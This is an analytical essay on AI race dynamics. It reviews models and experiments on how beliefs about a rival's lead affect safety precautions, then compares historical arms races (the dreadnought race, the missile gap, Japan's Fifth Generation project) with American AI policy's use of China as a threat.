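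Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since states gain little from skipping tests if the time saved hardly changes who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and riskier above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

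Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb could be built soon. The United States spent heavily on it, and went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Fear about Germany's progress also mattered. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent, so correcting a mistaken belief about a rival may not slow a programme that is already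 under way.

Public statements can also influence beliefs about decisiveness. The claim that whoever builds AGI a few weeks early will dominate the world implies that small leads matter enormously, and listeners who believe it have more reason to cut corners, whatever the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise risk needlessly. They gave excitement about language models as an example, since experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. Many now expect it within a decade, according to Rendall and colleagues, so some of what looked like hype may turn out to be right.

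These results are about true information, but a claim about the gap may be false. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they had not built, hoping the United States would stop competing. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of the real Soviet position might have prevented the race. A boast, unlike credible disclosure, gives the rival no way to check whether the claimed gap is real.

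Emery-Xu and colleagues sort other cases by the size of the gap and by whether both sides could see it. Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed in October 1957 that the Soviet programme was slightly ahead of the American one, and President Eisenhower made his delayed satellite project a priority. South Africa kept its nuclear programme hidden, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and did not set off a race. Argentina and Brazil knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and stayed out of the nuclear race. The cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them to illustrate it, and other explanations are possible. South Africa, for example, also had reason to fear isolation or retaliation if anyone discovered the programme.

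### Close behind and far behind

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent races, where the first firm to reach an invention takes the whole prize. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When competition does influence the winner, it does so only in the first stage of the race. In this model, telling a firm with a secure lead about its competitor would not change how it behaves.

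The same two economists added uncertainty about the technology in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows, because an extra month of work is worth most when it could decide who wins. A follower far behind gains little from that month, so it may slow down or give up, which economists call the discouragement effect. The effect also appears in *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later continuous-time version of the model.

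A leader who is told that a rival is close behind should therefore work faster, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the leader also becomes less careful. Being told that the rival is far behind gives the leader reason to relax. A lobbyist who wants more money for a national programme does best to describe the race as nearly level, because being hopelessly behind would discourage the government as much as being far ahead would reassure it.

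A rival that hears it is far behind may give up, but it may also gamble. If it has no chance of winning by careful work, it might deploy something it doesn't yet know how to control. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A government that calls its rival both hopelessly behind and an enemy may therefore encourage it to gamble.

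### What people do when they fall behind

Laboratory tests support only part of this. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, pairs of anonymous players invested in research, and average effort was highest among tied players. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of the 1987 model, gave it less support. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not have the predicted effect. Tied players invested more near the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so the tie may not have been the reason.

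Neither experiment let players trade safety for speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave that choice to more than 300 people playing in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

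Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at higher risk levels and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent. In an unplanned analysis, the opponent's behaviour mattered more. In a typical version of that analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80 per cent.

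The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only just. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Players also saw the real positions, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people react to a rival's visible carelessness than about how they react to a claim, and better evidence about private losses than about a shared disaster.

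In related theoretical work, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if one state worries less about a disaster and cuts corners, its opponent also chooses less safety than it would against a more careful state. Accusing a rival of carelessness may therefore make the accuser's own engineers less careful too, if they believe the accusation.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, is a richer but much looser source. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) looks back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, with nearly 200 hours of play. Two teams played governments and two played technology companies. In each round, every team divided up its research effort and chose up to two policy actions without knowing the others' choices for that round. A facilitator then decided the results of all the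 moves together. Teams could keep their research or policy actions secret afterwards.

In the games, companies generally ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. When one bloc did seem about to win, the losing bloc often used military force to stop it from deploying the technology. This outcome is worse than the patent models allow for, because a lagging firm in those models can give up but cannot attack the leader. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Governments usually had to impose any agreement to slow down, and deception was common even then.

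Over the four years, the facilitators became much more worried about military conflict and more willing to accept a Chinese "win", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In the race models' terms, such an agreement would reduce enmity because losing would be less bad.

The games are poor evidence for how real governments would act. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the rest. Most players were already interested in AI, and at least 21 games took place in Britain. Players may also have arrived believing that America and China were in a race. Nobody ran matching games with and without a public accusation, so the games can't show what effect an accusation has.

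### Where AI does not fit a race

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object that AI has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but military and commercial AI can keep improving, and a lead today may be gone in a year. They argue that a country could win for good only by using its advantage to conquer or permanently disable the other, which few people mean by winning. If they are right, the models exaggerate the harm of coming second, and much of the hostility in the debate is based on a mistake.

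The obvious exception would be an AI that improves itself so quickly that a small lead becomes permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would happen, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit progress. Rendall and colleagues think early stages of this self-improvement are arguably visible, because coding agents now do so much AI engineering. Even if no lead is permanent, a company can cut testing short to beat a competitor's next release.

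Armstrong and colleagues' model also holds capability fixed, whereas in AI the leader's progress helps the follower. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Publicly demonstrating a lead can therefore shrink it. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some knowledge leaks slowly. Firms have kept decades-long leads in making the machines that print advanced chips, because this depends on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy.

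Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions, although a laboratory in second place can cause an accident too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's share of the danger grows. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions.

Finally, AI has many competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent when everyone knows everything, with maximum capability and enmity both at 1. (If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the best of five is less likely to be weak.)

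When all rivals are equally hostile, the leader's safety in the full-knowledge case depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. If that team is another American company, a claim that China has drawn closer should change nothing until China is in second place. But when some rivals are more hostile than others, one further behind can determine the leader's safety. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese one is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 0.7. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.5, below the 0.57 that the Chinese rival would allow. If accusations then raise the Chinese rival's enmity to 1, its limit falls to 0.4, and the leader has to cut its safety to that level even though the Chinese rival is no closer.

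## Three earlier races: dreadnoughts, missiles and Japanese computers

The race models describe what a claim about a rival could do, but people in the middle of a race can rarely check such a claim. Historians can check claims from races that ended long ago by comparing one side's statements with the other side's records. The evidence is best for the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and for the American fear of Soviet missiles around 1960. The Western response to a Japanese computer project in the 1980s is less well documented but more relevant here because the project was about artificial intelligence. In all three cases, governments spent heavily against a rival that turned out to have less than its accusers feared.

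### Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1912

Germany chose Britain as its opponent years before British ministers publicly named Germany as a threat. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, planned the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 to give Germany about two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), Tirpitz meant this fleet to deter a British attack and to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world empire. In an internal draft memo of February 1900, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"*, his staff recommended a battle fleet as the only way to build "substantial naval power against England" and ensure peace.

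The published law was less direct. Its preamble, as a British member of parliament later translated it, referred to "the greatest sea Power", which could only mean Britain. It said the German fleet did not have to equal Britain's, because Britain would usually be unable to concentrate all its forces against Germany.

The British noticed, but Bönker finds that France and Russia had more influence on British shipbuilding until well after 1906. By then Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet, and Britain had launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so heavily armed that older ships looked obsolete, which reduced the value of Britain's own large stock of them. Germany began building dreadnoughts too, and a 1908 law provided for four large ships a year over the next four years.

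The public accusation came in March 1909, when the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the House of Commons that Germany had begun preparing four dreadnoughts ahead of its published timetable. According to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, he admitted that the news had greatly surprised the government in November. He added that Germany no longer needed 30 months to build a ship that Britain could build in 24. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, was more cautious. According to another report in the archive, he said he believed that Germany was collecting materials for only two of the four ships.

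The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, had better evidence of early German battleship building than many historians once assumed. David Lloyd George, the finance minister, opposed the extra spending and dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip". Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* uses Admiralty files to show that the reports came from several sources. Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, reported in October 1908 that shipyards seemed to have contracts for two battleships at least six months early, before the German parliament had voted the money. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, travelled to Danzig to see the Schichau shipyard. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work on a large battleship had already begun.

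Dawson also reported that Krupp, Germany's main manufacturer of heavy guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909. Nickel was used in armour and guns, and the main British arms companies together used roughly that much in a year. The Admiralty trusted Dawson more than H. H. Mulliner, the manager of a rival company, who had sent warnings about Krupp since 1906. One captain wrote on Mulliner's letter that he would like to hear the same from "an unprejudiced source". Dawson's company, Vickers, also stood to profit from naval orders, but Seligmann thinks officials trusted him because of his naval background.

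British planners had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, based on the published timetable. The Admiralty now forecast 17 and thought 21 possible. Britain would have 18 by then. The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the Leader of the Opposition, thought Germany could have 21 by July 1912 and might have 25.

Germany replied that it did not intend to speed up its programme any further. Asquith called this an "explicit and most distinct declaration" but told the Commons that it was not a pledge. The Opposition then proposed a vote of censure on the government. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), the official record of debates, the member who moved it accepted that the German government was sincere and that Britain had no legitimate grievance against Germany, which was acting within its rights. But he argued that Britain still had to prepare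 for whatever Germany was able to build, because a declaration of intention "may become obsolete in a week" while a battleship took two years to build.

At the end of March, Tirpitz gave the German parliament a fuller explanation. He said he had promised two shipyards their contracts early to get a better price. The yards would receive no money until parliament approved the funds, and he expected the ships 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. He added that if a yard had started early to avoid dismissing workers, his office had not asked it to.

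This explanation was largely true, and the British had already heard part of it from their own side. Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor in Berlin, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep the yards busy during a slump. Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, gave McKenna the same explanation in a letter that month. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and now he had to admit that he had done so. Fisher wrote to a royal secretary, "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" Like Iraq's true denials before the 2003 invasion, Tirpitz's assurance came from a government that listeners already distrusted.

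Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. For 1909 the government proposed four, with the power to order four more if needed. The Opposition wanted all eight at once, and the Conservative politician George Wyndham supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Critics mocked the second four as "phantom ships", according to a speech in Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*. The government committed itself to them in July, when it could also point to the dreadnoughts that Italy and Austria-Hungary were planning, and Britain built all eight. The navy's budget for 1910–11 reached £40.6 million, which McKenna himself called "gigantic" in Hansard (1910).

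Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, seven fewer than the Admiralty had forecast and three fewer than the British had expected before the scare. It did not reach 21 until after the war had begun. Tirpitz had brought forward only two contracts, so the lower of the ministers' two figures for early ships was right. Neither ship entered service early. A year after the scare, a minister told parliament that the official German completion date for both was 8 April 1912 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1910).

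The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. The German navy kept changing its designs, and a monopoly supplier delivered the armour late. British visitors could see the cranes and new workshops at Krupp but knew little about these delays. The dispute in 1909 was about ships that hardly existed yet, so forecasters had to infer Germany's future output from its factories. James Lewis's remark that anyone could count battleships is true only of finished ships.

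Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of using the German threat to get a larger budget. Seligmann disagrees, partly because the people who raised the alarm took risks to do so. Asquith had appointed McKenna to resist the navy's demands, and McKenna risked his political career by supporting them. The junior admirals on the Admiralty's board threatened to resign together. A private letter from one of them gives the same forecasts of 17 and 21 German dreadnoughts that the public heard. This is good evidence that they believed their warning, but not that they judged the German threat fairly.

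### How much the naval scare changed

Cabinet opponents of a large programme thought four ships would be enough, and the admirals had first asked for six. The scare therefore added between two and four ships to one year's orders. It may have affected the timing more than the total. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told parliament that Germany's programme would eventually produce 33 dreadnoughts and that Britain would have to build a new fleet whatever happened. He thought only the time available was in doubt.

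There is also little sign that Germany built more because of the eight ships. The law of 1908 had already set its building rate, and the government was struggling to raise the money. Bönker considers the race decided almost as soon as it started. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Bönker also argues that the essentials of both programmes were never negotiable, because shipbuilders, political parties and a navy-loving public in each country supported them. Many historians of the Royal Navy go further and doubt that Germany was central to British naval policy.

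British statements may have had more effect on Germany in two other years. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior navy minister, said that the British navy could strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had been declared. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalls that several people, including the Kaiser, then pressed him to ask for many more ships. He resisted and offered to resign. The following year he asked only for six large cruisers that parliament had refused in 1900 and the extra money that dreadnoughts required.

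In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco during a dispute with France, and Lloyd George publicly warned that Britain would take France's side. Tirpitz told the German chancellor that Germany had suffered a diplomatic defeat and should respond with a new navy bill. The chancellor feared that a bill would mean war. After long negotiations, the bill provided for two extra ships and kept a third squadron in constant service. Bönker writes that the talks held while Germany was considering this bill ended any real hope of a naval agreement.

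This sequence looks more like a spiral than the scare of 1909 does. Lloyd George's public threat humiliated the German government, and Tirpitz used the humiliation to get more ships. But Tirpitz wrote his memoirs after Germany had lost the war, partly to defend the fleet against Germans who blamed it for the conflict. He had also wanted a strong fleet long before Lloyd George spoke. The speech was itself a response to the gunboat, so words alone did not start the quarrel.

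### The bomber and missile gaps, 1955 to 1961

American alarm over Soviet nuclear forces began with aircraft. In 1955 the Soviet Union flew heavy bombers over Moscow at an air show, and American analysts forecast that it would have hundreds by the end of the decade. Politicians spoke of a "bomber gap", and Congress voted more money for B-52s than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested. From 1956, photographs of Soviet airfields taken by the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

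By then missiles were replacing bombers as the main concern. In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" in the Soviet Union and might already be a crash programme. According to an essay by the CIA (1975), officials argued about this judgement for several years because they knew little about what the Soviet Union was building.

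As a senator, John F. Kennedy publicly warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the charge became an important part of his 1960 presidential campaign. He accused the Soviet Union of being dangerously strong and Eisenhower's government of letting it get ahead. Khrushchev seemed to confirm the charge with his boasts, including a claim that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

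The intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the numbers. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts they had made in 1960. They appear here with the revised figures of September 1961 from Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified estimate in the State Department's published records:

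| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | In 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| **Air Force, 1960** | 200 | 700 |
| **CIA, 1960** | 150 | 400 |
| **Army and Navy, 1960** | 50 | 200 |
| **Air Force, September 1961** | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Joint estimate, September 1961** | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The highest figures in both years came from the Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs and had most to gain from a Soviet lead. But the Air Force also had to survive a Soviet attack, so its high figures do not prove bad faith. The forecasts depended more on assumptions than on secret information. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence and forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately, though they did worse on shorter-range missiles.

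Some American analysts had doubts before the election. In early 1960 a group from the armed services, the CIA and the NSA examined every place where the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs. In April the group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site. The official estimate had projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year. The group briefed Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, who told Kennedy in July that the agencies disagreed, according to Military Wiki.

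Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but found it hard to say why in public. The U-2 flights were secret until the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, and acknowledging them would have meant admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. Even afterwards, he did not want to reveal what the photographs showed. His own agencies' official forecasts also still predicted a large Soviet force, so publishing them would have helped Kennedy. His better evidence was that the photographs had not shown the missiles, but they covered only part of the country.

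The new government soon found that its campaign claim was weak. In January 1961 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the gap, looked through photographs from the new Corona spy satellites. They found no launchers for the first Soviet ICBM, though these were large and should have been easy to see. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March Kennedy still asked Congress for more missile submarines and for greater capacity to build Minuteman, a new American ICBM.

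By September the agencies had agreed on a "sharp downward revision", although the Air Force dissented. Kennedy learned from these estimates that the missile gap was a myth, as Bird notes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history. Even the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was probably too high, since historians now count about four at the Plesetsk base and a couple more at the test range. Weapons and Warfare quotes Khrushchev's later admission that this first missile had been "only a symbolic counterthreat to the United States".

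The analysts of 1961 sensibly explained that the first Soviet ICBM worked well but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. Earlier forecasters had taken a successful test as the start of mass production. Like the Admiralty in 1909, they knew roughly what the rival could build and assumed it would build as fast as possible.

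According to the same estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so the danger to America's allies was real. Khrushchev's claims of great striking power therefore had some basis, though his propaganda suggested that the missiles could reach the United States. The ICBMs came later, and a subsequent estimate from the Office of the Historian puts the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964.

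### What the missile gap added

The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a large fleet of missile submarines. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that, with more accurate information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal. Because he had made many of the decisions himself, his admission is the best evidence that false beliefs about the Soviet Union led the United States to build more weapons. But he was defending his own record, and he blamed uncertainty about Soviet plans in general, of which the campaign slogans were only a small part.

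It is harder to say how much those slogans contributed. Eisenhower had begun the Minuteman and submarine programmes before Kennedy's campaign. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a declassified talking paper, argues that the crisis was caused by the effect of Soviet missile tests and space flights on officials, legislators and the public, and that the intelligence estimates only contributed to it. The agency had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but its point about the tests is fair. Sputnik would have frightened Americans even if Khrushchev had been silent and Kennedy had campaigned on something else.

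The campaign probably mattered most for how Kennedy responded to the corrected missile estimates. He had told voters that the country was behind, so he would have found it difficult to order fewer missiles than Eisenhower, whom he had blamed. This is a domestic version of the audience costs that Fearon described. The evidence is circumstantial, because the Air Force and many in Congress also wanted more missiles.

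### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1961 the American government used its new information publicly. Gilpatric told a business audience in Virginia that, after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. The two governments were in a crisis over Berlin, where Khrushchev's threats depended partly on people believing his claims about Soviet missiles. The speech was meant to show him and America's nervous allies that the American government no longer believed those claims. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, responded within days, telling the Communist Party's congress that the threat did not frighten his country.

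Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* credits Gilpatric's speech with ending the myth of the missile gap. Some historians think the speech also helped bring about the Cuban missile crisis a year later, by telling the world how large the American lead was. The Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but it had hundreds with ranges of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles, and the longer-range ones could reach Washington from Cuba. Khrushchev could therefore, they argue, reduce the American lead quickly and cheaply by moving weapons he already had.

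The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Khrushchev settled on the plan in the spring of 1962, about half a year after the speech, and he had other reasons. The United States had sponsored a failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and he expected another attempt, as Schaub assumes. He also resented American missiles in Turkey. Air & Space Forces Magazine emphasises his belief that Kennedy was weak, which he formed after the failed invasion and a summit in Vienna. If that was his main reason, the speech did not provoke him, though it failed to change his impression of Kennedy.

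Khrushchev explained his motives to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to remove the missiles from Cuba. The record of their conversation, published by the Cold War International History Project (2024), is unusually early evidence. But Khrushchev was justifying a retreat to an ally, so he had reason to cite motives that made the retreat look like a success.

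The theory also has to separate the effect of the American lead from the effect of announcing it. Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, and that everyone else he had been trying to impress now knew as well. Because he had relied on bluff, he could reasonably fear losing influence over Berlin and among his own allies. But the Americans had already learned the truth from satellites, and they would probably have bargained harder even if Gilpatric had said nothing. The speech may have made Khrushchev's problem more urgent and more embarrassing, but the imbalance gave him the stronger reason to act.

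The false claim of a missile gap may also have contributed to the crisis. According to Marine Corps University, it increased tension between the two countries and helped bring American missiles to Europe. These included the missiles in Turkey that angered Khrushchev. If so, exaggerating Soviet strength in the late 1950s helped create one of his grievances, in addition to any he had over the 1961 disclosure of Soviet weakness.

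### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981 to 1992

The third case began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a public research plan, the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, at a conference in Tokyo. Its planners wanted machines that nobody, including Japan, yet had. The machines would draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, work on many steps at once and communicate with people in ordinary language.

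Western observers soon treated the plan as a threat. The best-known warning was the 1983 book *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*, by Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan could dominate the next computer industry, and they urged the United States to organise a national response. Journalists and computer professionals used similar language, and people came to call the project "Japan's challenge", according to *Project START*.

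Their main evidence was the plan itself and Japan's record in other industries. Japanese companies had recently taken large shares of the markets for cars and memory chips, so a new programme from the same ministry seemed credible. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because those companies had improved existing products, while the Fifth Generation project depended on solving research problems that nobody knew how to solve.

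MITI did not deny its ambition, but it presented the project as a contribution to basic research, partly to answer complaints that Japan copied other countries' inventions. It also invited foreign scientists to take part. This openness did little to calm Western governments. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation written after the project ended, the official delegations at the conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computers.

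Several programmes followed within three years. American companies formed a joint research company called MCC. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman estimate its extra spending at about 1 billion dollars over ten years. Britain's Alvey programme had about £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry most of the rest. The first phase of ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, had about 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account), half paid by the Community and half by the participating companies.

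Japan spent a little under 57 billion yen, or about 320 million dollars, on its project between 1982 and 1994, according to Akarinohon's encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*. The American initiative alone cost roughly three times as much as the Japanese project that had helped to justify it. The comparison is inexact because the Japanese figure excludes companies' own spending and the American programme also had military aims. Still, the spending gives a better idea of the contest than the language of the time did.

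Japan's researchers built working parallel computers and the software to run them, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary processors improved so fast that specialised machines lost most of their advantage. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone, and after the project ended it stopped funding large computer research projects. Japan did not come to lead the computer industry, and the project did not produce the machines Western governments had feared.

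The responses also fell short of their most ambitious aims. DARPA had promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle eventually followed roads at low speed, but before the programme ended the agency gave up the larger goal of machine intelligence and moved its money towards fast parallel computers. In Britain, Alvey brought companies and universities together but did not rescue the national computer industry. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

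ESPRIT had the more lasting effect, because it changed how Europeans did research. Before it, companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact, and most researchers looked to the United States for technical leadership. The evaluation of the Japanese project concludes that joint research at a stage too early for commercial competition then became the standard method for publicly funded programmes. People evaluating a disappointing project have a reason to look for benefits elsewhere, but European governments did continue to fund research this way, so the exaggerated fear of Japan seems to have had a useful result.

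These programmes might have happened without Japan. DARPA had paid for AI research since the 1960s and had its own uses for it. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun discussing joint research with Europe's largest electronics companies before the Tokyo conference. The dates fit Donahue's account in *The Next Generation Computer*, which describes the United States as having "followed suit" after Japan, but the Japanese plan may mainly have given officials a good argument for programmes they already wanted.

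### Where words added to the race

The fairest way to compare the three cases is to ask what each government would have done if it had known only the rival's real programme. By this test, public accusations mattered least in the naval race. Tirpitz was building a fleet against Britain, and Britain would have built many more dreadnoughts anyway. The false part of the alarm concerned two ships begun a few months early and how fast Germany could finish them. This error probably led Britain to build a few ships sooner, and there is no sign that it led Germany to build more in return.

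Public statements had the largest relative effect in the computer race, because the West had almost nothing else to respond to. If governments had waited to see the Japanese machines, they would have found little to fear. But the response did little harm, since researchers on all sides were spending money on laboratories and Japan did not answer the Western programmes with a larger one. The computer race is therefore a poor example of a spiral of escalation.

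Of the three races, the missile gap had the most serious consequences and came closest to a spiral. The false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead, encouraged by Soviet boasts, helped lead the United States to build weapons faster and in larger numbers. Those weapons gave Soviet leaders a real reason to catch up, and after the Cuban crisis they built a very large ICBM force. Even so, it is too strong to say that words caused the race. In September 1961, after lowering their estimates of the Soviet force, American analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practical. If they were right, a better-informed United States could have built fewer missiles and still faced much the same Soviet force by the end of the decade.

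Correcting the error did not reverse the spending in either military case. Tirpitz explained the early contracts in March 1909, but Britain still committed to the last four ships in July. In February 1961 McNamara found no evidence of a large Soviet missile programme, but Kennedy still asked for more missiles in March. In both countries, supporters of a larger programme had reasons for it that did not depend on the disputed figure, and once the rival had become the public justification, a lower estimate of its strength did not make them ask for less.

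## How naming China has been used in American AI policy

Since at least 2017, American companies and officials have pointed to China when asking for public money, military contracts, chip controls, chip sales and lighter regulation. Some of these requests conflict. China is a real and ambitious competitor, as Germany and the Soviet Union were, so the question is how exaggerated each warning was and whether it changed what the government did.

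### From a warning to a measure

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a matter of survival so that an audience accepts measures it would otherwise refuse. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applies the idea to AI companies. A speaker first declares that something threatens the survival of a group, such as the nation or the West. This succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim, and the listeners who matter most are those who can grant money or change rules. Measures that were hard to justify then start to look legitimate or even necessary.

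Werner's main example is an article that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in the Washington Post in 2024. Altman warned that if China took the lead in AI, it would force foreign companies to share user data and would build better tools for spying and cyberattacks. He was addressing the American government, and he wanted large investments in AI infrastructure through public-private partnerships. Werner points out that Altman used "we" to mean both himself and the United States, so a reader who accepted the danger was already close to accepting OpenAI as part of the answer. She adds that in 2023 AI companies were still describing their work as a project for all humanity.

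A speaker can securitise a danger that is real, whereas threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. To show threat inflation, one has to compare the claim with what the speaker could have known at the time. For example, Kennedy's talk of a missile gap is easier to criticise after July 1960, when the CIA's director told him that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

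### Money, contracts and regulation, 2017 to 2022

One of the earliest and most suspicious AI cases dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". China published a plan that year to become a world leader in AI, but a public plan for an industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. The story relies on officials' memories of private conversations, and Altman may have believed what he said. OpenAI later raised billions privately, including 13 billion dollars from Microsoft.

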